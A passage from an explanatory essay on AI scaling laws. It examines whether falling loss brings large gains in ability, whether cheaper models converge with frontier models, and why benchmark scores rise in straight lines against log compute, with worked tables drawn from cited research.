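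The comparison is weaker for a power law, because the compute required grows only as a power of the quality wanted, while the constant factor shrinks threefold every year, which is an exponential improvement over time. That efficiency gain alone lowers the excess loss by about 15% a year. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the excess loss halves in under two years.

It is also unclear whether algorithms change only the constant, because the evidence conflicts. Hestness and colleagues found nothing in 2017 that changed the exponent. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work from the same MIT group found that much algorithmic progress depends on scale and increases the exponent, which would make large models gain more from it than small ones. Even a small change has a considerable effect. Moving the exponent from 0.15 to 0.18 cuts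 the increase in compute needed to halve the excess from about 100-fold to about 50-fold.

The argument from falling costs depends on developers continuing to find efficiency gains at about the current rate, which no law guarantees. If those gains slow while the exponent stays small, each further reduction in loss will take more money as well as more operations.

### Why cheap models might catch up

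Gundlach and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech argue that if costs fall for everyone, flattening returns will let "meek" models, meaning those with small compute budgets, approach the performance of the largest. A big developer moves along the curve faster, but it soon reaches the part where moving further improves performance little, and the small developer keeps catching up.

Their model has two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One never increases its budget. The other increases it by a factor of 3.57 a year, a figure they get by dividing the historical fivefold annual growth in training compute by the growth in hardware performance. Both benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. They also train on the same kind of data, and their losses follow

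L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The table shows what these assumptions imply for the excess loss.

| Year | Growing budget | Excess, fixed budget | Excess, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 | 3.3 |
| 9 | $95 million | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 5.9 |
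| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 10.7 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though one developer ends up spending over four million times as much as the other. With Kaplan's smaller exponent and no other change, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about 10 years. If the large budget stops growing after five years, the difference changes little, because by then the large developer is already on the flat part of the curve.

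To interpret the difference, they ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which gives 13 tokens in year 3 and 44 in year 12. They take the increase as support for convergence, but 44 tokens is only about 30 words, so an ideal observer would still notice the gap quickly, though real readers would need more text.

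Someone who only wants to use a model, not train one, catches up faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute to train, so the user can soon afford to run the largest existing model.

Their evidence is mixed. Using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, they found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. For models with a fixed training budget, they lacked compute figures, so they used parameter counts, which they call a very rough measure. The gap between these models and the best looked constant or growing, but they judged the data inconclusive. In January 2026, MIT's Initiative on the Digital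 Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) summarised the research more confidently, describing models with far more modest resources as approaching the capabilities of the best, which fits the pricing data better than the training data.

Gundlach and colleagues also say where the argument may fail. It treats learning as an approach to one fixed target, the distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can change the target, so a richer developer's models might learn different things, not just the same things more exactly. Models with nearly the same loss might also differ greatly in ability. For example, few tokens in a corpus involve elementary arithmetic, but predicting them well requires the rules of arithmetic. In competitive games, where an opponent looks for situations the other side handles badly, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep increasing its lead.

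The last column of the table shows another weakness, which Fogelson and colleagues examine in their 2026 paper. The difference in excess loss shrinks, but the ratio keeps growing, from 1.8 in year 3 to 10.7 in year 12. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates eventually vanishes, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, but one without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

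Their example is two software engineers using coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the most expensive model eventually loses its advantage for this engineer. The second wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate, and that length has no limit. The same improvement helps both, but only the second keeps gaining from larger models. For an AI company, this difference determines whether heavy spending buys a lasting or a temporary lead. Diminishing returns in loss therefore imply convergence only for uses like the first engineer's.

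### Whether value can outrun cost

Ord also concedes that heavy spending on scaling may make economic sense. He thinks AI researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed by the scaling laws because there was so much room to spend more. In his view, a large company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the run might be a good deal if it led to systems that could do more than half of all human work. Financial returns could also rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If they rose faster than spending, that would explain why a small number of companies each invest as much as they can. He concludes that the scaling laws show poor but predictable scaling, and allows that progress has been impressive over time, though not per unit of resources.

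At constant prices, a developer who halves the excess loss needs the result to be worth about a hundred times as much to keep the same ratio of value to training cost. If effective compute per dollar grows 3.9-fold a year, a developer who waits three and a half years can halve the excess loss for no more than the previous run cost. The sooner the developer trains the new model, the more its value must rise to keep the ratio the same.

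Ord restated his position a year later in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining will keep holding, but he believes the practical strategy of adding more chips to get more useful abilities is losing effectiveness for pretraining and will soon do so for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This could happen even if the laws hold perfectly, because each step needs exponentially more input. New methods might take over as old ones fade, and the long-run trend would then be a stack of S-shaped curves, which is how he describes Moore's law.

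Ord expected the "tail-wind" from scaling to weaken to perhaps half its former strength, so that it would still matter but no longer be the main thing deciding who leads. When Ben West, another participant, asked whether it would halve again with every generation, Ord said that he meant only a substantially smaller effect and that the details were hard to describe. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards more than in 2026, partly because developers could still expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute they spent on pretraining.

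West also raised the argument about value with him. OpenAI had published two charts in which its compute and its revenue each roughly tripled every year, and presented the growth in compute as driving the growth in revenue. West described an argument against this that he considered an implausible simplification. If an AI's work is worth an hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, which cannot offset costs that more than double. He asked for evidence on how value changes with ability.

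Ord could not settle the question, but he doubted OpenAI's explanation. If tripling compute causes revenue to triple, the exponent linking them is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for loss. He found it hard to believe that revenue, which also depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers, would follow compute so closely, even through a change from pretraining to reinforcement learning and reasoning. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, or that the company set its prices so that revenue kept pace with investment. He did not think that a tenfold increase in compute in one of those years would have raised revenue tenfold.

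## How could a small fall in loss bring a large gain in ability?

Ord's figures are about loss, and what they imply for ability depends on how ability changes as loss falls. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. For a given body of training data, ability is therefore some function of loss. If that function were close to a straight line, ability would level off along with the loss. Several arguments suggest that it is steep, at least in places, but each has a weak point.

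### A few tokens decide the answer

Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution to a maths problem, and one token, a plus or minus sign, decides whether the solution is right. A small model gives the right sign a probability of 20%, and a larger one gives it 80%. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 nats. Averaged over all 200 tokens, the fall is only 0.007 nats, less than 0.4% of Chinchilla's total loss, but the larger model solves the problem four times as often.

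In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), Fang and colleagues looked for such tokens in long documents, where the answer to a question may depend on something thousands of tokens earlier. They picked out the tokens that a model predicted much better when given the long text than when given only a short stretch of it. These made up a small portion of ordinary text, but on the LongEval test, the method identified the answer tokens with up to 98.2% accuracy. In one comparison, perplexity averaged over only the key tokens correlated at −0.96 with scores on long-document tasks, so models with lower perplexity on those tokens almost always scored higher. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary perplexity predicts ability well on short texts, but three teams found that it did not track how well models understood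 long ones.

The correction does not help everywhere. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied it to different styles of written-out reasoning, using Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. The key-token measure gave rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, depending on its settings, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The method was meant for long documents, so it may have missed the decisive tokens because the reasoning was short.

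A model can also have a low average loss and still give a wrong answer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a transformer of a common type copies some endlessly long string with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. For example, suppose a model copying 999 zeros followed by a one gives every digit a 99.9% chance of being zero. It gets the last digit wrong, with a loss of 6.9 nats, but its loss on each of the others is 0.001, so its average loss is only about 0.008.

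Lower loss can accompany lower accuracy even when the answer is a single token, with no other tokens to average over. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. If it is right 80% of the time but always 99% sure, its loss is 0.93. A second model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% sure has a loss of 0.61. The second model has the lower loss, despite being less accurate, because confident mistakes add a lot to the first model's loss. So loss on the token that decides an answer may fall because the model's confidence is better calibrated, even if it gets no more answers right. When Veličković and colleagues tracked a model as it trained on a simple task, they found that a shift between the training and test data was a main cause of this mismatch.

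### Many rare skills under one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat a network's knowledge as a large collection of separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills in order of how often the training text calls for them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out the simplest version of the derivation. Each token depends on one skill, and learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α). After the network has learned n skills, the share of tokens whose skill is still missing is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so

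L ≈ a + (b − a) × c × n^(−α),

where c is a constant. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the network's size, the excess loss falls as a power law of size with exponent α. The table works this out for α = 0.34, Hoffmann's exponent for size.

| Skills learned | New skills since the row above | Tokens whose skill is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 17% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 3.6% |
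| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in network size lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before, but it brings ten times as many new skills. Returns therefore don't diminish when measured by the number of skills.

The new skills are also much rarer. In this example, the 100th skill comes up about once in 1,700 tokens and the 10,000th about once in 800,000. Some rare skills may be valuable, such as recognising an unusual disease, while others may be trivial, such as knowing the line-up of a forgotten football team. The network learns them in order of frequency, regardless of how useful they are to people. A larger network also doesn't always gain more skills, because the amount of distinct text limits how many there are to learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* points out that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills.

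The evidence for separate skills is still thin. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted curve on artificial datasets. For real language models, they sorted behaviour into skills automatically and found only tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies follow the power law the theory requires. Kangaslahti and colleagues later split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden (cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026). This fits the theory, but a sudden improvement on a task might come from one reusable skill or from several partial ones learned together.

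### Small errors add up over long tasks

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it finishes a 200-step task 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time. At 99.5% per step it finishes 37% of the time. Half a percentage point per step nearly triples the success rate. (The same arithmetic applies to a test that counts an answer only if every token in it is right.)

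Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to ask how long a task a model can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps at which the model's success rate on the whole task falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Length finished half the time | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | under 0.01% |
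| 98% | 34 steps | 2% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 82% |

When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. For that length to keep doubling from 1 step to 64, success per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. On a test of single steps, the gains would shrink from 21 percentage points to 1, even though the task length doubled each time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

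Compounding does not make compute any more productive, though. If the error rate per step falls in proportion to the excess loss, halving the excess doubles the length of task a model can complete. On Hoffmann's constants, that takes about a hundred times the compute, and a tenfold increase would add only about 40% to the length. Errors might fall faster than the excess loss, for instance if the decisive tokens improve more than the average, but that is a further assumption.

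Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns. The gains did not seem to shrink with size, although Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

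The results also show that the formula is too simple, because accuracy fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. A model with a steady 99% would have lasted 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and found that the more mistakes a model saw in its own history, the more it made. Very large models coped well with a long record that contained no errors, but size did not stop models from following earlier mistakes. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering did stop this. In a separate test of how many steps a model can carry out in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Longer tasks are therefore weak evidence for the returns to network size unless the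 models being compared reason to the same extent.

The calculation also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If it detected and corrected 90% of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% would act like 0.1%, and it would finish 82% of 200-step tasks. Halving the error rate would then raise that to 90%, a far smaller gain than from 13% to 37%. The multiplier is largest for long tasks in which the work can't be checked, and many real jobs allow checking.

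### How long a text can pass as real

The ideal observer that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare two models can also tell a model from a human author. Each token in a human-written passage shifts the log odds towards the human author by, on average, the model's excess loss, which is 0.247 nats for Chinchilla. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 requires a shift of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, which takes about 19 tokens. If the excess loss halves, it takes about 37 tokens.

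Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, built a forecasting method on this link, which Epoch calls the direct approach. They reason that if an expert cannot tell a model's long outputs from skilled human work, the model must be about as competent as the humans who produced that work. A model's k-performance is the number of tokens a judge needs to tell the two apart. Real judges miss much of the evidence, so the method multiplies the number an ideal judge would need by a slowdown factor. Their team guessed that this factor probably lies between about 10 and 290. The next table uses a factor of 50 and scales up Chinchilla's run with Hoffmann's constants.

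| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Excess loss | Tokens needed by an ideal observer | Tokens needed by a judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.247 | 19 | 930 |
| 100× | 0.124 | 37 | 1,900 |
| 10,000× | 0.062 | 74 | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.032 | 146 | 7,300 |

People would notice if a model could pass for human over 1,900 tokens instead of 930. But this gain follows the same slow power law, with each doubling of length requiring about 100 times as much compute. The number of tokens has no upper limit, so the gains never stop, but each further doubling still requires that much more compute.

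The forecasts are also very sensitive to the constants. To pass for human over a 10,000-token paper with the same judge, a model would need an excess loss of about 0.023, which takes roughly nine million times Chinchilla's compute on the published constants but under 50,000 times on Epoch's refit. Barnett and Besiroglu called their estimates highly speculative and said nobody had yet tested the method. They had to adjust their first distribution because it gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. They proposed measuring the slowdown factor by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated guesses about who wrote it.

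The method gives only an upper limit on the compute needed for a given ability. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists among its key assumptions that indistinguishability is sufficient for competence but not necessary. For example, a program can play Go superbly in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. Models may therefore master a task long before their text passes for human, so the slow growth in the table is a poor guide to when they will master it.

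### What lies near the floor

Another possibility is that the last part of the loss to disappear carries the most meaning, as Pachocki also claims about language models. The best experimental support comes from Henighan and colleagues, whose image models kept getting better at classifying images as they grew, while their loss on generating images levelled off.

Their models generated images of 32 by 32 pixels one colour value at a time, so each image was a sequence of 3,072 tokens. To turn a model into a classifier, they replaced its output layer with one that assigned labels, then trained the whole network further on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Pretraining hardly helped the small networks but helped the large ones a great deal. Networks trained from scratch to classify images began to overfit as they grew, fitting their training images too closely and doing worse on new ones.

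By their fitted formula for the generating loss, 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13), going from 10 million parameters to 400 million lowers the total by only about 3%, from 2.41 to 2.33 nats per token. The excess above 2.20 falls by 38%, from 0.21 to 0.13, so there was still a lot to learn. Over a whole image, the remaining excess is about 650 nats for the smaller network and 400 for the larger. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so naming the right one takes at most ln(1000), or 6.9 nats. Classification is therefore a tiny part of what the generating loss measures, and it could improve a lot while the loss falls too little to see on the curve.

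Henighan and colleagues also suggest that pretraining may have kept the larger networks from overfitting the labelled images. In that case, the gain came from being able to use a larger network without overfitting, rather than from meaning in the last bits of loss. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations, because size and loss changed together.

They did separate size from loss in a different experiment, on generated maths problems. Networks of different sizes that had reached the same training loss did about equally well on test problems, including problems harder than any in training, so size helped only by lowering the loss. This agrees with the finding that Lourie and colleagues rely on, and it suggests that lowering the loss can matter even near the floor. However, a maths question fully determines its correct answer, so the true floor there is zero, unlike the floor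 for ordinary text.

### Millidge's puzzle about brain size

Human beings seem to offer a natural experiment, which Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, described in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022). Across species, intelligence appears to rise slowly with the number of neurons, much as the scaling laws describe for networks. Among humans, brain volume varies by much less than a factor of two. If one brain is 20% larger than another, Kaplan's exponent for size would give it a loss only 1.4% lower. Yet human ability seems to vary enormously. By Millidge's account, people three standard deviations above the average in IQ produce most intellectual advances, while people three below it struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

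Millidge considers four answers. First, people may be at a point on the curve where a tiny fall in loss makes many more tasks solvable, in which case the scaling laws greatly understate the value of size. Second, differences in human ability may be small in absolute terms and only look large because IQ tests leave out the many tasks that everyone or nobody can do. Third, the differences may have little to do with size, for example if harmful mutations make the brain's signals noisier. Fourth, some brains may have a better architecture, though Millidge doubts this because differences in architecture should show up in brain scans and would not produce a smooth bell curve of IQ. He favours a mixture of the first and third answers, with a little of the second.

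On the first answer, Millidge suggests that the number of solvable tasks might grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. The quantization model has this property, since a network ten times larger learns ten times as many skills. But differences in human intelligence support the idea only if brain size causes them, and the evidence for that is weak. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* reports that total brain volume correlates only weakly with intelligence in MRI studies. Volume is also only a rough measure of the number of neurons, and Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* that he knows of no study that has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

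One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Scaling laws vs individual differences* compared human brains to a set of training runs in which every setting differs a little and some of the chips multiply wrongly. These faults average out across a species, so the effect of size shows, but between two individuals they can easily outweigh it. Millidge agreed that settings like these, the biological counterparts of a learning rate, explain the smooth spread of IQ better than architecture does. If that is right, clever people have brains that are better trained but about the same size, and their loss may be much lower than other people's. We could then learn almost nothing from the puzzle about how much ability a small fall in loss brings.

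### What the remaining loss consists of

All of these arguments depend on at least some of the fall in loss coming from learning things that matter. A sceptic can reply that most of what a large model still gets wrong is trivial. Some of these errors, such as not knowing whether an unknown writer prefers "grey" or "gray", are part of the floor. But a model can remove excess loss by memorising a website's layout or a shop's address, which doesn't make it better at solving problems.

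Under Hoffmann's constants, a hundredfold increase in compute over Chinchilla's lowers loss by about 0.12 nats per token, or about 60 nats over a 500-token page. Raising a decisive token's probability from 20% to 80% lowers its loss by 1.39 nats. If only 1% of the improvement went to such tokens, the model would get about one more of them right every two pages. For the larger model to be barely more capable, the useful share would have to be well below 1%, or the improvement would have to be spread across many small changes in probability, such as from 20% to 22%, that alter few answers. Both are possible, because pretraining does not give important tokens more weight than trivial ones.

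Lower loss may not bring greater ability, because imitating text is not the same as solving problems. Suppose that 40% of a forum's answers to a question are wrong. A perfect predictor of that forum gives wrong answers a probability of 40%, and its excess loss is zero. Beating people at prediction also does not show that a model matches them at other tasks. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes a test in which people saw up to 120 tokens of web text and judged which of two candidate tokens came next. From 1,640 such comparisons, the paper estimates a human perplexity worse than that of language models, at a time when those models still failed at many things that people find easy.

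A reader of Barnett's post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, raised this objection to the direct approach in the discussion. If people predict tokens worse than probably any GPT model, why should a low loss indicate human-level reasoning? Barnett replied that his method depends on whether people can tell a model's long outputs from real text, and has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. A long passage of working software or sound mathematics is hard to fake without the skill to write it. Text also records a good deal of problem solving, including the arithmetic that Gundlach and colleagues mention. Barnett's reply is most convincing for text by competent authors, and he wanted scaling data from a more relevant source than general web text, such as scientific papers.

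The link between loss and ability also varies by task. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Other studies they cite found abilities that appeared only in larger models, tasks on which larger models did worse, and tasks on which performance fell with size and then recovered.

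## Do benchmark scores rise by equal steps for each tenfold increase in compute?

Claims about a model's ability usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. When developers plot benchmark scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, the points often lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Loss, by contrast, falls by less with each tenfold increase as it nears its floor. The straight line could mean that ability improves more steadily than loss, or it could result from the way any score has to move between its lowest and highest possible values.

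### Why the middle of the curve looks straight

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, and no model can score more than 100%. Suppose that questions differ in how much compute a model needs before it gets them right, with a few easy ones, a few very hard ones and most in between. As compute grows, the score first creeps up from 25%, then climbs quickly while models master the bulk of the questions, and then creeps towards 100% when only the hardest remain. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is the logistic function,

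score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where b is the score from guessing, b + a is the ceiling, x₀ is the midpoint and k is the steepness. The table uses a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 1, with x counting tenfold increases in compute.

| Compute | Score | Points gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | – |
| 10 | 33.9% | 5 |
| 100 | 45.2% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 62.5% | 17 |
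| 10,000 | 79.8% | 17 |
| 100,000 | 91.1% | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 96.4% | 5 |

The middle of this curve is nearly straight. Between scores of 39% and 86%, it stays within 1.6 points of a line over a thousandfold increase in compute. The score on a 500-question test has a sampling error of about two points in that range, so nobody could detect the bend from a handful of models. Returns would seem to be accelerating to someone who saw only the first three rows, and progress would seem to be stalling from the last three alone.

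### What a straight line implies about cost

The best-known example came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement included two charts of accuracy on AIME, a contest for elite high-school mathematicians. One showed accuracy against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used in answering, with compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves" with both. A straight line on such a chart means that equal gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute, which Ord compares in Forethought's essay to brute force, such as a program trying every possible solution in turn.

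Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a test score, and a score of 50% takes one unit of compute. Reaching 60% then takes nine more units, 70% another 90, and 80% another 900. The total compute required doubles about every three points.

Compute can grow exponentially too. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rate Ord cites, the score on this test rises by about 11 points a year, which looks like steady progress. But a developer who added the same amount of compute each year would see the gains shrink quickly.

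The line cannot continue forever. In this example it reaches 100% after a 100,000-fold increase in compute and an impossible 110% after one more tenfold increase. The real curve has to bend before then, and the straight stretch contains almost no information about where. Equal gains in score also remove a larger share of a model's mistakes as scores rise. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while going from 80% to 90% removes half, which is one reason some researchers prefer a log-odds scale.

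OpenAI's charts are weak evidence about larger networks, because the extra compute went into training a reasoning model and running it for longer on each question. But whenever a score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

### Why single benchmarks are hard to forecast

Developers can't forecast benchmark scores as well as they forecast loss, though they could come close if every score followed a known S-curve. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the predictability is lost. They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The families included many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training,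 so both size and amount of training varied. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results tracked their training compute.

The measure closest to pretraining loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this measure had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options, which compares it only with those options, lowered that share to about 40%. Scoring accuracy, which gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability, weakened the correlation with compute further.

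The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, is smoother than accuracy, and earlier work had suggested that smoother measures make scores more predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that using it did not restore the link with compute that was lost when the correct answer was compared with the other options. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the results, the scoring steps weakened that link in the same order at least 82% of the time.

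A model's loss on the right answer doesn't determine its multiple-choice accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option. Suppose it gives the right option 40%, for a loss of 0.92 nats. If the other three options get 20% each, it answers correctly, but if one of them gets the remaining 60%, it answers wrongly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that wrong options usually gain probability along with the right one as compute increases, perhaps because a better model also learns which answers sound plausible. For a given probability on the right option, the probability on wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. To forecast accuracy, one would therefore need a separate forecast for every wrong option on every question, and they leave open whether this can be done reliably.

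These results concern correlations on single questions, and a benchmark's average score can change much more smoothly than the results on its individual questions. If a thousand questions each flip from wrong to right at a different amount of compute, the average rises smoothly even if nobody can predict which question will flip next. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that errors from wrong options do not simply cancel out in an average, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is competing with the right answer. But they also cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found that single tasks can be hard to predict while averages over dozens of varied benchmarks show clearer trends.

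Averaging over benchmarks of different difficulty also makes the trend straighter, because the easy ones flatten out while the hard ones begin to climb. If three copies of the S-curve in the table have midpoints spaced a thousandfold apart in compute, their average gains between 7.7 and 8.3 points for each of the first six tenfold increases after the easiest curve's midpoint. Such an index can look linear over a millionfold range of compute even though none of its parts does. It stays linear only as long as it contains tests that are still hard for the newest models.

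### Predicting scores from loss

Researchers also predict scores from the average loss on held-out text instead of from compute, often with the same S-shaped formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested this on 66 tasks. They fitted one curve per task to training runs of models with 90 million to a billion parameters, then predicted accuracy in runs they had not used for fitting. They gave the formula the true loss at the point they wanted to predict, so they did not have to forecast the loss as well.

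The S-curves' predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. That error is small partly because scores on many tasks varied little. On the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, always guessing the task's average score from the earlier runs would have been off by 2.4 to 8.8 points.

Hu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to make the same predictions. Its inputs were the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run and the probability that the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of text. Its predictions were off by 1.99 points. A version that used only past accuracies, without the loss, still beat the S-curve on nine of the ten listed benchmarks. The full network correctly predicted which of two training setups would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-curves.

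Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging the loss over tokens discards useful information, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a few tokens can decide an answer. They also think no simple formula fits every task, since some scores rise steadily, others level off and a few get worse.

The S-curves were least accurate on models unlike those Hu and colleagues had used to fit them. Their error on Pythia, an older family of open models, and OLMo-Hybrid, which mixes transformer and recurrent layers, was about four times their error on new runs of the models used for fitting. Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid differed from those models in size, design and training text at once, but other experiments suggest that the training text matters most.

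### When the training text stays the same

According to Lourie and colleagues, the training text determines a curve that links loss to ability on each task, a model's loss determines its place on that curve, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to reach that loss. They trained networks with 4 million to 268 million parameters on one collection of educational web pages and plotted accuracy against loss. The shape of the curve varied greatly from task to task, and on some tasks accuracy rose over some ranges of loss and dropped over others. But on each task, models with the same loss had similar scores, in line with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' earlier result.

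One check compared two transformer designs that put their normalisation layers in different places. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. One design was much harder to train well, but both fell on the same trend of accuracy against loss.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a similar regularity when they trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on a limited supply of text. Some runs used only new text, some repeated the same text for many passes, and others used paraphrases written by another model. On each of five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and SQuAD, accuracy rose steadily as loss fell, and runs of every size and method lay on a single curve of accuracy against loss.

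Their models did little better than chance on harder tests such as GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For those tests, Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. These results also fell on one curve, but the measure is itself a loss. It corresponds to the first stage of Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, before the comparison with wrong answers weakens the link. The curve therefore does not show that a slightly larger model would solve more of the problems.

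Qin and colleagues found steady curves and Lourie and colleagues found irregular ones, but the two teams used different tasks, so their results do not conflict. Both results apply to small models, and Lourie and colleagues state that changing the training text breaks the link between loss and ability. This makes charts of successive commercial models hard to interpret. If a company trains its next model on ten times the compute and also on better text, the extra compute moves the model along the curve while the better text shifts the curve itself. A straight line through such models on a chart of score against compute therefore reflects the combined effect of everything that changed, not the effect of compute alone.

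### A straight line is hard to square with a flattening loss

If loss determines the score and loss flattens, the score cannot keep rising by equal steps unless it becomes increasingly sensitive to loss. Suppose the score curve for a four-option test has its midpoint at Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94, with a steepness of 10 per nat. With Hoffmann's constants, a hundred times the compute raises the score from 62.5% to 83%. The next hundredfold increase raises it to 90%, and the one after that to 92%. Even with infinite compute, the score would reach only 94%, because the loss would have reached its floor.

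Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, observed something close to this when they enlarged the networks but kept the text fixed. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, far less text than developers normally use for models of that size. With the usual settings, larger models began to overfit. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, prevented this, and the loss then fell smoothly with size towards a limit of 3.43 nats. By their fitted formula, going from 140 million parameters to 1.4 billion lowers the loss by 0.34 nats, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.03.

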